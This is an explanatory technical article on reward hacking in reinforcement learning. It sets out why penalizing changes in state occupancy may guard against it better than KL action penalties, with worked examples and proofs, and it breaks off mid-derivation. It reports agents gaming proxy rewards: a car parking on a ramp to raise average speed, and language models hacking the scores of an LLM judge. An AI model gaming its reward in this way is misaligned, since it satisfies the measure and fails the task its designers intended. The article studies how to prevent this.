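# Penalizing changes in state occupancy, rather than in actions, to prevent reward hacking

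## Proxy rewards, base policies and the states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, for its actions, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Designers supply the reward, but for most real tasks they cannot write down everything they care about. A complete reward for a self-driving car would have to cover speed, comfort and traffic law, with the right weight on each. Designers therefore use an imperfect proxy reward, and an agent can score well on it while doing badly at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

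A common safeguard against reward hacking penalizes an agent for choosing different actions from those of a policy its designers already trust. An alternative is to penalize differences in the states the agent visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, of the University of California, Berkeley, first proposed this in a 2023 ICML workshop paper, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. They released a longer preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version, retitled *Correlated Proxies*, at ICLR in April 2025.

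### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car waiting to join a highway, the state might include the positions and speeds of that car and the cars nearby, and the action might be how hard to accelerate. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training a reinforcement learning agent means adjusting its policy.

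A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to every pair of a state and an action. To add up rewards over time, one needs to decide how much later rewards count, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, settles this: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, says roughly how many steps ahead matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply it by $1-\gamma$, which gives

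$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$, which many textbooks leave out, makes the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the return is on the same scale as a single step's reward.

Those same weights define the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

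$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The last factor is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Summing over actions gives a state-only version, $\mu_\pi(s)$.

Suppose a car spends its first three steps on an on-ramp and every later step on the highway, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Its occupancy of the ramp is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271$, which leaves 0.729 for the highway. A car that never leaves the ramp has a ramp occupancy of 1. Let the reward be 1 for each step on the highway and 0 for each on the ramp. The first car's return, from the definition, is $0.1 \times (0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \cdots) = 0.729$. This equals its average reward under the occupancy measure, $0.271 \times 0 + 0.729 \times 1$.

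The agreement holds in general. The expected reward at step $t$ is a sum over state-action pairs, each pair contributing its reward times the probability that the agent is there at step $t$. Weight this sum by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, add over all $t$, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. What multiplies $R(s,a)$ is then exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, so

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

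In this formula, the return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including one nobody has managed to write down. Much of the argument for penalizing changes in occupancy depends on this fact.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a case of reward hacking in simulated traffic. Cars on an on-ramp have to merge into highway traffic. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a reinforcement learning policy controls the acceleration of a few. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the policy for the average speed of all the cars.

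Rewarding average speed instead of short commutes looks harmless, since fast traffic usually means short commutes. Small neural networks trained on this reward learned to merge the car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks achieved a higher average speed by stopping the car on the ramp and leaving it there. The average rose because highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer slowed down for merging. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car made no progress.

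In a hypothetical example, nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all ten then travel at 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the other nine speed up to 30, the average is 27. The reward is 8% higher in the second case, even though the stopped car never finishes its trip.

In the traffic example, average speed is the proxy reward $\tilde R$, the imperfect reward that the agent trains on. Designers may write a proxy by hand, as in this case, or fit it to data. The true reward $R$ captures what they want, which here is low total commute time, but the agent has no access to it during training. An experimenter who builds a simulator can compute the true reward afterwards, but someone deploying a real system generally cannot.

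How badly must the agent do before its behavior counts as hacking? Almost any policy trained on a proxy will fall somewhat short of the best possible true reward, and it would be odd to call every shortfall a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the line with a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which is the trusted policy that training starts from or stays near. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a policy whose true reward is lower than the base policy's, that is, when $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$. Below that line the designers would have done better to skip the training and use the base policy as it was. (The definition also requires the proxy to be a sensible one to begin with, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits.)

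In the traffic example, the base policy imitates ordinary human driving. A human-like driver merges, so a car that stops forever does far worse than the base policy. A trained car that merges a little more smoothly than a person does better, even if a much better policy exists. In the recorded talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) also argues for comparing against the base policy because it represents the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that produced the data for a learned reward. Average speed was a good guide to commute time among drivers who merge, but nobody had considered drivers who stop.

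### The action penalty

If the proxy is reliable near the base policy's behavior, an obvious precaution is to stay near it. The usual way of doing so compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. The measure of difference is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, taken under the first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

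It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. The logarithm is the natural one. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sum_{s} \mu_\pi(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The action penalty measures how much the trained policy's action probabilities differ from the base policy's in each state the trained policy reaches, averaged over time with the usual discounting. The training objective is the proxy return minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent maximizes only the proxy return. As $\lambda$ grows, the trained policy moves back towards the base policy, and at very large values training makes little difference.

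*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to optimal control and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model fitted to people's judgments scores a language model's answers. The base policy in RLHF is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward.

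However, not all training uses a KL penalty, and the penalty does not always prevent reward hacking. The default setup in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) had no KL penalty and trained models on scores from a second language model acting as judge. The trained models hacked those scores badly. Adding a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, left the hacking much the same at every strength, as measured by a stronger judge.

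### The occupancy penalty and three ways to measure it

The action penalty uses states only to weight differences in action probabilities, with more weight on states where the trained policy spends more time. Being in an unusual state adds no penalty by itself. A car could sit in a spot where human drivers almost never sit and incur no penalty for it, as long as its action probabilities there matched those of the human model.

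The proposal of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan is to measure the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures instead. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\, D\big(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big),$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. This second term is the occupancy penalty. It can use state-action pairs or, where the rewards depend on the state alone, just the states. It is harder to compute than an action penalty. A program can read action probabilities straight off the two policies, whereas in any environment of realistic size it has to estimate occupancies from recorded behavior.

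The choice of $D$ has changed over the life of the proposal. Besides KL divergence, two other measures matter. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. The chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence is the average ratio between the distributions, taken under the first, minus one. An equivalent form uses squared differences:

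$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1 = \sum_x \frac{(P(x) - Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}.$$

When $P$ and $Q$ are the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies, the density ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is how many times as often the trained policy visits $x$ as the base policy does.

Take a world with two states, the ramp and the highway. The base policy spends 10% of its discounted time on the ramp and 90% on the highway, while the trained policy divides its time equally. The density ratio is 5 on the ramp and about 0.56 on the highway. The three measures come out as follows:

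- Total variation: $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.5 - 0.1| + |0.5 - 0.9|) = 0.4$.
- KL divergence: $0.5 \log 5 + 0.5 \log 0.556 \approx 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.51$.
- Chi-squared divergence: $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0.556 - 1 \approx 1.78$.

The sizes mean little on their own, since the three have different scales and $\lambda$ can absorb a constant factor. What separates them is how they respond when the trained policy spends time in places the base policy hardly visits. Keep the trained policy at 50% on the ramp and let the base policy's share shrink:

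| Base policy's time on the ramp | Total variation | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 1.61 | 24.25 |
| 0% | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation barely changes between the first row and the second. KL divergence about triples because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, while $\chi^2$ divergence grows almost fourteenfold because it depends on the ratio itself. In the last row, the trained policy visits a state that the base policy never visits, so the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences are both infinite.

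An earlier version of the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues stated its theory in terms of total variation but trained its agents with KL divergence, which they found more stable to calculate. The ICLR version favors $\chi^2$ and subtracts $\lambda$ times the square root of the divergence from the proxy return. The square root grows much more slowly than the divergence itself, and is 1.33 and 4.92 in the first two rows of the table.

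## How small changes in actions produce large changes in the states visited

The argument for penalizing occupancy begins with actions that the agent cannot undo. A trained policy may take such an action only slightly more often than the base policy, yet spend far more time in the states that follow. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. One small turn of the wheel sends the car over the edge, and it then stays at the bottom.

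### A robot at the top of the stairs

An example with two states can quantify the effect. A robot vacuum cleaner is on a landing above a flight of stairs. At each step it either stays on the landing or drives over the edge, and it cannot climb back up. The base policy drives over the edge with probability 0.001 per step. The proxy reward is the dust collected plus the number of wheel turns, and the wheels spin fastest when the robot is lying on its back at the bottom. Suppose training on this proxy raises the probability of driving over the edge to 0.01 per step, and let $\gamma = 0.99$.

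If the robot goes over with probability $p$ at each step, it is still on the landing after $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$. After 100 steps this comes to 90% under the base policy and 37% under the trained one. Weighting each step by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and adding gives the occupancy of the landing:

$$\mu(\text{landing}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t (1-p)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

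For the base policy this is $0.01/0.01099 = 0.910$, so it spends 9% of its time at the bottom of the stairs. For the trained policy it is $0.01/0.0199 = 0.503$, so it spends about 50% of its time there.

The action probabilities have hardly moved. On the landing, the KL divergence between the two policies is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.0230 - 0.0090 = 0.014.$$

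The robot's actions have no effect at the bottom, so we can assume both policies act alike there and the divergence is zero. The trained policy spends half its time on the landing, so the average divergence is 0.007. Shifting from 50:50 to 60:40 between two harmless options would produce a larger divergence on the landing, 0.020, than this tenfold rise in falls.

A longer horizon makes the mismatch worse. The next table keeps both policies the same and changes only the discount factor.

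| γ | Effective horizon | Base policy's time at the bottom | Trained policy's time at the bottom | Average action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.9% | 8.3% | 0.0129 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.0% | 49.7% | 0.0071 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.0013 |

As the trained policy's time at the bottom rises from 8% to 91%, the average action KL falls to a tenth of what it was. The robot incurs the penalty only on the landing, where the two policies differ. Once it has fallen, it can lie at the bottom indefinitely without further penalty, and a longer horizon gives more weight to those unpenalized steps.

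### The effective horizon as a multiplier

There is a limit to how far the states can drift for a given difference in actions, and it comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved that for any two policies

$$\text{TV}(\mu_\pi, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

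The left side is the total variation between the state-action occupancies. The right side is the average total variation between the action probabilities, multiplied by the effective horizon. For state occupancies alone, the multiplier is slightly smaller, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound also holds if the average is over the states that the trained policy visits.

If two policies differ by 0.01 in their action probabilities at some step, at most 0.01 of the probability can move to different next states. In the worst case, that probability never returns to the states the other policy visits, so it counts at every later step with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on, which add up to the multiplier $1/(1-\gamma)$.

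On the landing, the robot's action probabilities differ by 0.009. The average difference over the trained policy's time is 0.0045, and multiplying this by 99 gives an upper bound of 0.45 on the difference in state occupancy. The actual difference is 0.41, close to the largest the bound allows.

Xu and colleagues also describe an example where the bound for states holds with equality. The agent makes one choice at the first step and then stays forever in one of two end states. The expert goes left with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first step has a weight of 0.01, so the average difference in actions is 0.0005. The difference in state occupancy is 0.0495, which is 99 times as large.

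This multiplier matters to imitation researchers because it affects two ways of copying an expert differently. Behavioral cloning matches the expert's action probabilities on recorded states. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead matches the expert's state-action occupancy, using a second network that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. When returns are measured without the factor $1-\gamma$, Xu and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in return grows with the square of the effective horizon for cloning but only linearly for GAIL. They caution that this does not make GAIL better overall, since the bound assumes that GAIL has optimized its objective properly. An action penalty is much like cloning, because it also controls action probabilities directly and the states visited only indirectly.

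### Nearly all the reward for a tiny penalty

The March 2024 preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues turns the two-state example into a general result, Proposition 3.1. It concerns true rewards between 0 and 1. Choose any small positive numbers $c_1$ and $\delta$, and any large number $c_2$. Then there is an environment, a true reward and a base policy for which both of the following hold:

- Some policy has an average action KL of at most $c_1$ from the base policy, yet its true return is lower by at least $1 - \delta$.
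- Every policy that is optimal for the true reward has an average action KL of at least $c_2$ from the base policy.

In such an environment, an action penalty would barely discourage the loss of almost everything, and it would heavily discourage the best available behavior.

The proof again uses only two states, but this time the agent starts in the bad one. In this first state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or leave permanently, for a reward of 1. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives slightly less, $1 - \delta/2$. The base policy leaves the first state with a small probability $p$ at each step. After leaving, it nearly always takes the slightly worse action.

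A policy that never leaves the first state differs from the base policy only by removing a small chance of leaving, so its action KL is $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$. Setting $p = 1 - e^{-c_1}$ makes this exactly $c_1$. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the base policy spends nearly all its discounted time in the second state, even though it leaves the first slowly. The base policy then earns at least $1-\delta$, while the policy that never leaves earns nothing.

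The optimal policy leaves at once and then always takes the better action. If the base policy takes that action with probability $q$, always taking it has an action KL of $\log\frac{1}{q}$ per step, which grows without bound as $q$ approaches 0.

With $c_1 = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 10$, the construction gives a discount factor of about 0.9995 and a base policy that leaves with probability 0.00995 per step. The base policy's return is 0.905. The policy that never leaves has a return of 0 and an action KL of 0.01. The optimal policy has a return of 1 and an action KL of 10, so its penalty is a thousand times larger.

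The result about optimal policies concerns a gain of at most $\delta$, because the base policy already earns at least $1-\delta$ and no policy can earn more than 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the exact optimum can be very far from the base policy in action KL, but they do not prove with this construction that a large improvement must be far away when a near-total loss is close by. The result about losses does not have this limitation, although it depends on a discount factor chosen to suit the penalty. For a fixed discount factor, the bound of Xu and colleagues rules out a near-total loss once the difference in actions is small enough.

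### A strong enough action penalty does limit the states

A similar bound exists for KL divergence, and *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves it in a few lines. Let $A$ be the average action KL over the states the trained policy visits, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between the two state-action occupancies.

The occupancy of a state-action pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability of the action there. The density ratio for the pair is therefore a ratio for the state times a ratio for the action, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

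$$D = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu_\pi(s) \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s)\big) + A.$$

The next step is to limit the state term. A policy's state occupancy is a mixture: with weight $1-\gamma$ it is the distribution of starting states, and with weight $\gamma$ it is the distribution reached by drawing a pair from the state-action occupancy and letting the environment move one step. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. Both policies start from the same distribution, so that part contributes zero. For the remaining part, the environment applies the same transition probabilities to both policies' pairs, and passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The state term is therefore at most $\gamma D$. Substituting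 this into the chain rule gives $D \le \gamma D + A$, and hence

$$D \;\le\; \frac{A}{1-\gamma}.$$

Dividing the average $A$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted sum of the action KLs at each step. For the robot, $A$ is 0.0071, so the sum is 0.71. The occupancy KL is 0.56, with 0.55 from the states and 0.007 from the actions.

$D$ is also never smaller than $A$, because the state term in the chain rule cannot be negative. The occupancy KL therefore lies between $A$ and $A/(1-\gamma)$, and for the robot it is 79 times $A$. If $\gamma = 0$, as in the usual treatment of a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, both limits equal $A$ and the penalties are the same.

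It would therefore be wrong to claim that an action penalty leaves the states uncontrolled. For every policy, an action penalty of strength $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ is at least as large as a KL occupancy penalty of strength $\lambda$. Any policy that scores below the base policy under the occupancy penalty also scores below it under the stronger action penalty. (Laidlaw and colleagues later proved that almost no form of action penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, but their counterexample fixes the penalty first and then chooses $\gamma$ to defeat it.)

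Some researchers use the same reasoning to argue for action penalties. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to operate phone apps and websites by looking at the screen. The paper notes that small mistakes compound over a task and change which screens the agent sees. Its training reward is an imperfect proxy because it credits only the demonstrator's action, even where several would have worked. The paper reports that a moderate KL penalty, which much recent work on such agents drops, makes scores on recorded steps better predictors of success on whole tasks.

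Their theoretical support is a bound on how over-represented any screen can become relative to its share of the recorded data. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the worst over-representation rises by at most $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a task and $\rho$ is the share of the rarest state in the data. For a task of 20 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a rarest state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the bound permits a rise of about 2,800. It confirms that a tighter limit on changes in actions also limits changes in the states visited, but it is far too loose to explain by itself why the penalty helped Yang and colleagues in practice.

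### The price of that strength

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an action penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking tends to prevent useful change as well. They found it hard to tune the penalty to avoid both problems in some of their environments. One of these was an insulin simulator in which slightly smaller doses led to very different glucose levels.

In the robot example, suppose the proxy reward per step at the bottom of the stairs is 1 higher than the base policy's reward per step on the landing. Going over the edge ten times as often then raises the proxy return by 0.407, the increase in the fraction of time spent at the bottom. To cancel this gain, an action penalty needs a strength of $0.407/0.0071$, or about 58, while a KL penalty on state-action occupancy needs only $0.407/0.56$, or about 0.73.

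Suppose the robot also has a harmless way to improve. On the landing it can use weak or strong suction, and the setting doesn't affect where it goes. Strong suction collects one more unit of dust per step, which both the proxy and the true reward count, but the base policy uses it only 10% of the time. With a KL penalty on a choice like this, the optimal policy multiplies each option's base probability by $e^{\text{gain}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The use of strong suction rises from 10% to 10.2% at $\lambda = 58$, and to 30% at $\lambda = 0.73$.

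At these strengths, each penalty only cancels the robot's gain from a tenfold increase in falls. The robot would still gain from a smaller increase, so a designer would want to strengthen whichever penalty they used, and the robot would then use strong suction even less. The action penalty is still the worse choice because it must be about 79 times as strong as the occupancy penalty to offset the same gain from falling, and that strength also applies to the suction setting.

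### Large action changes that leave the states alone

If the robot switched to strong suction at every step, its action KL would be $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ on the landing and 2.10 on average. This is about 300 times the action KL of the policy that falls down the stairs, but the robot would spend exactly as much time in each state as it does under the base policy.

A small change in the states visited therefore cannot guarantee a small change in actions. A lemma in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows that in the extreme case, where the next state never depends on the action, all policies have the same state occupancy, however different their actions are.

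A penalty on state-action occupancy, however, also penalizes the change in suction, because the pair "on the landing with strong suction" has become more frequent and "on the landing with weak suction" less frequent. By the chain rule, which *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) also proves, the state-action KL always includes all of the average action KL. Only a state-only penalty omits it. This is why, in the example above, strong suction rose no further than 30%, whereas under a state-only penalty the robot would use it all the time.

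The same distinction matters for Proposition 3.1. The following figures are for the worked case with $c_1 = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 10$. Each divergence is measured from the base policy.

| Policy | True return | Average action KL | State occupancy KL | State-action occupancy KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.905 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never leaves the bad state | 0 | 0.01 | 3.04 | 3.05 |
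| Optimal | 1 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 10.05 |

Both kinds of occupancy penalty penalize the disaster heavily, whereas the action penalty barely penalized it. But a KL penalty on state-action occupancy still penalizes the optimal policy more than the disaster, just as the action penalty does. Only the state-only penalty correctly penalizes the disaster more. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a good argument that action penalties miss large losses, but it does little to show that state-action occupancy penalties restrict the optimal policy less.

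A state-only penalty, however, does not protect against errors in how the proxy values actions. If strong suction tore up the carpet and the sensor counted the fibers as dust, the robot could use strong suction at every step without penalty, unless the state included the condition of the carpet. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore give theoretical support for the state-only version only when rewards depend on the state alone.

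### Where the base policy has no experience

The base policy has so far been a reasonable guide in every state, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out in the 2024 preprint that it may not be when designers learn it from data. A single odd action can take the agent to a state the data do not cover, where the base policy may behave badly.

Suppose a base policy has learned to drive from recordings of human drivers, almost none of which show a car facing the wrong way on a highway. If a trained policy makes one strange turn and ends up in that position, the base policy's action probabilities are unreliable there, and it may keep driving the wrong way. The trained policy incurs no action penalty for doing the same, but it does incur one for correcting the mistake. If the base policy would turn around with probability 0.01, turning around for certain has an action KL of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ at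 that step.

Xu and colleagues describe the same process in behavioral cloning, where a policy that leaves the expert's states makes larger errors and reaches even less familiar states. Penalizing an agent for departing from a cloned policy's actions can keep it making those errors. An occupancy penalty gives the agent a reason to turn around, because each step it spends facing the wrong way adds to its time in a state that the base policy rarely visits.

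## What an occupancy penalty guarantees about the true reward

The March 2024 preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues gives a simple guarantee, Proposition 3.2, for rewards between 0 and 1. For any two policies and any such reward,

$$\big|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \big|\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)\big|.$$

The proof uses only the fact that a return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of occupancy times reward. The difference between two returns is therefore the sum of the differences in occupancy, each multiplied by the reward for that pair. No reward exceeds 1, so no term exceeds the difference in occupancy.

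Suppose the true reward for the robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs is 1 on the landing and 0 at the bottom. Training cut its time on the landing from 0.910 to 0.503, so its true return fell by 0.407. The summed difference over the two states is 0.815, twice the actual loss. Occupancies add up to 1, so the time a policy gains in some pairs equals the time it loses in others. With a reward between 0 and 1, the return can fall by at most the total time lost, which is half the summed difference and is called the total variation. A reward of 1 on every pair that the trained policy visits less often, and 0 elsewhere, produces exactly this loss.

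If every hack that worries a designer would lower true return by more than some amount $C$, keeping the summed difference below $C$ rules them all out, even though nobody knows the true reward. But the proposition does not involve the proxy, so it can limit a loss but cannot guarantee an improvement, which would require some assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

### Which proxies are worth optimizing

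An early candidate for such an assumption, unhackability, was very strict. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can raise its proxy return in any way without lowering its true return.

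Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never. Any rise in the proxy then adds at least 1 to the true reward, and leaving the kitchen dirty subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall when the proxy rises.

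The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, both returns become 0.5, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This follows because returns are linear in the time spent in each state-action pair, and stochastic policies can mix small changes in occupancy in almost any proportion. The result holds even among policies that already do well on the proxy, so nearly every useful proxy is hackable by this standard. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and they suggest studying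 when hackable proxies are approximately safe or safe under limited optimization.

Laidlaw and colleagues ask for much less. They require only that the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together where the base policy goes. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Each reward's average over those pairs is the base policy's return. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation puts both rewards on a common scale:

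$$\tilde Z = \frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma}, \qquad Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}.$$

The proxy is a correlated proxy if

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[\tilde Z\, Z\big] > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each pair weighted by the base policy's occupancy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the resulting definition of reward hacking in one of its proofs and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

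How close two rewards are depends on how state-action pairs are weighted. The blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an ICLR 2024 paper of the same name, treats rewards as vectors and measures closeness by the angle between them, with every state-action pair counting equally. Given a limit on that angle, the paper's method stops training as soon as some reward within the limit might begin to fall. In a comment, John Wentworth objected that real proxies fail because they stop tracking the goal outside a certain regime. He cited the British bounty on dead snakes, which worked as a proxy for fewer snakes until people began to farm them. A co-author replied that two rewards can look close under one policy's distribution and be far apart under the uniform one.

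Defining a good proxy by its correlation with the true reward under the base policy allows for such cases. The number of dead snakes is a good proxy when people hunt wild snakes, and average speed is a good proxy when drivers merge. If the base policy never produces snake farms or cars parked on the ramp, the definition does not constrain the proxy's value for them.

### Learned rewards

When designers fit a proxy to data, its training error can give a lower bound on $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.8 that if the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards, over the base policy's state-action pairs, is at most $\epsilon\sigma_R^2$, then $r$ is at least $1 - \epsilon$.

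The proof expands the squared error into the two variances, minus twice the covariance, plus the squared difference between the means. Dropping the last term, which cannot be negative, leaves

$$2\,\text{Cov}(R, \tilde R) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma_R^2 + \sigma^2.$$

A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the right side is at least $2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}\,\sigma_R\,\sigma$. Dividing by $2\sigma_R\sigma$ gives $r \ge \sqrt{1-\epsilon}$, which is slightly better than the lemma's bound. If the squared error is 36% of the true reward's variance, the lemma guarantees a correlation of at least 0.64, and the sharper version guarantees at least 0.8.

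The lemma applies directly to a reward fitted by least squares to ratings of the base policy's behavior. Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, with a different training loss, so the lemma covers them only if their squared error is also small. In either case, a small error on the base policy's data does not limit the error on behavior the base policy never shows.

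### From correlation to a guarantee

The main result of the ICLR version, Theorem 5.1, turns a correlation under the base policy into a promise about a different policy. Let $\tilde G$ be the trained policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, divided by $\sigma$, and let $G$ be its gain in true return, divided by $\sigma_R$. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\;\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}\Big).$$

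The theorem holds for every policy that visits only state-action pairs the base policy sometimes visits. If a policy visits any other pair, its $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The proof starts by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error:

$$\tilde Z = rZ + e.$$

Under the base policy, $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, so $e$ also has mean 0. Its variance is the average of $(\tilde Z - rZ)^2$, which is $1 - 2r \cdot r + r^2 = 1 - r^2$. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is therefore the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the base policy.

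Under the trained policy, the average of $\tilde Z$ is $\tilde G$ and the average of $Z$ is $G$, so the average error is $\tilde G - rG$. The trained policy may seek out pairs where the error is large and positive, and the next step limits how far it can succeed. Write $L$ for the density ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}$. Multiplying by $L$ turns an average under the base policy into an average under the trained one. Since $e$ averages to 0 under the base policy, subtracting 1 from $L$ changes nothing, and

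$$\tilde G - rG = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[(L - 1)\,e\big].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of $e$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The mean square of $L - 1$ is

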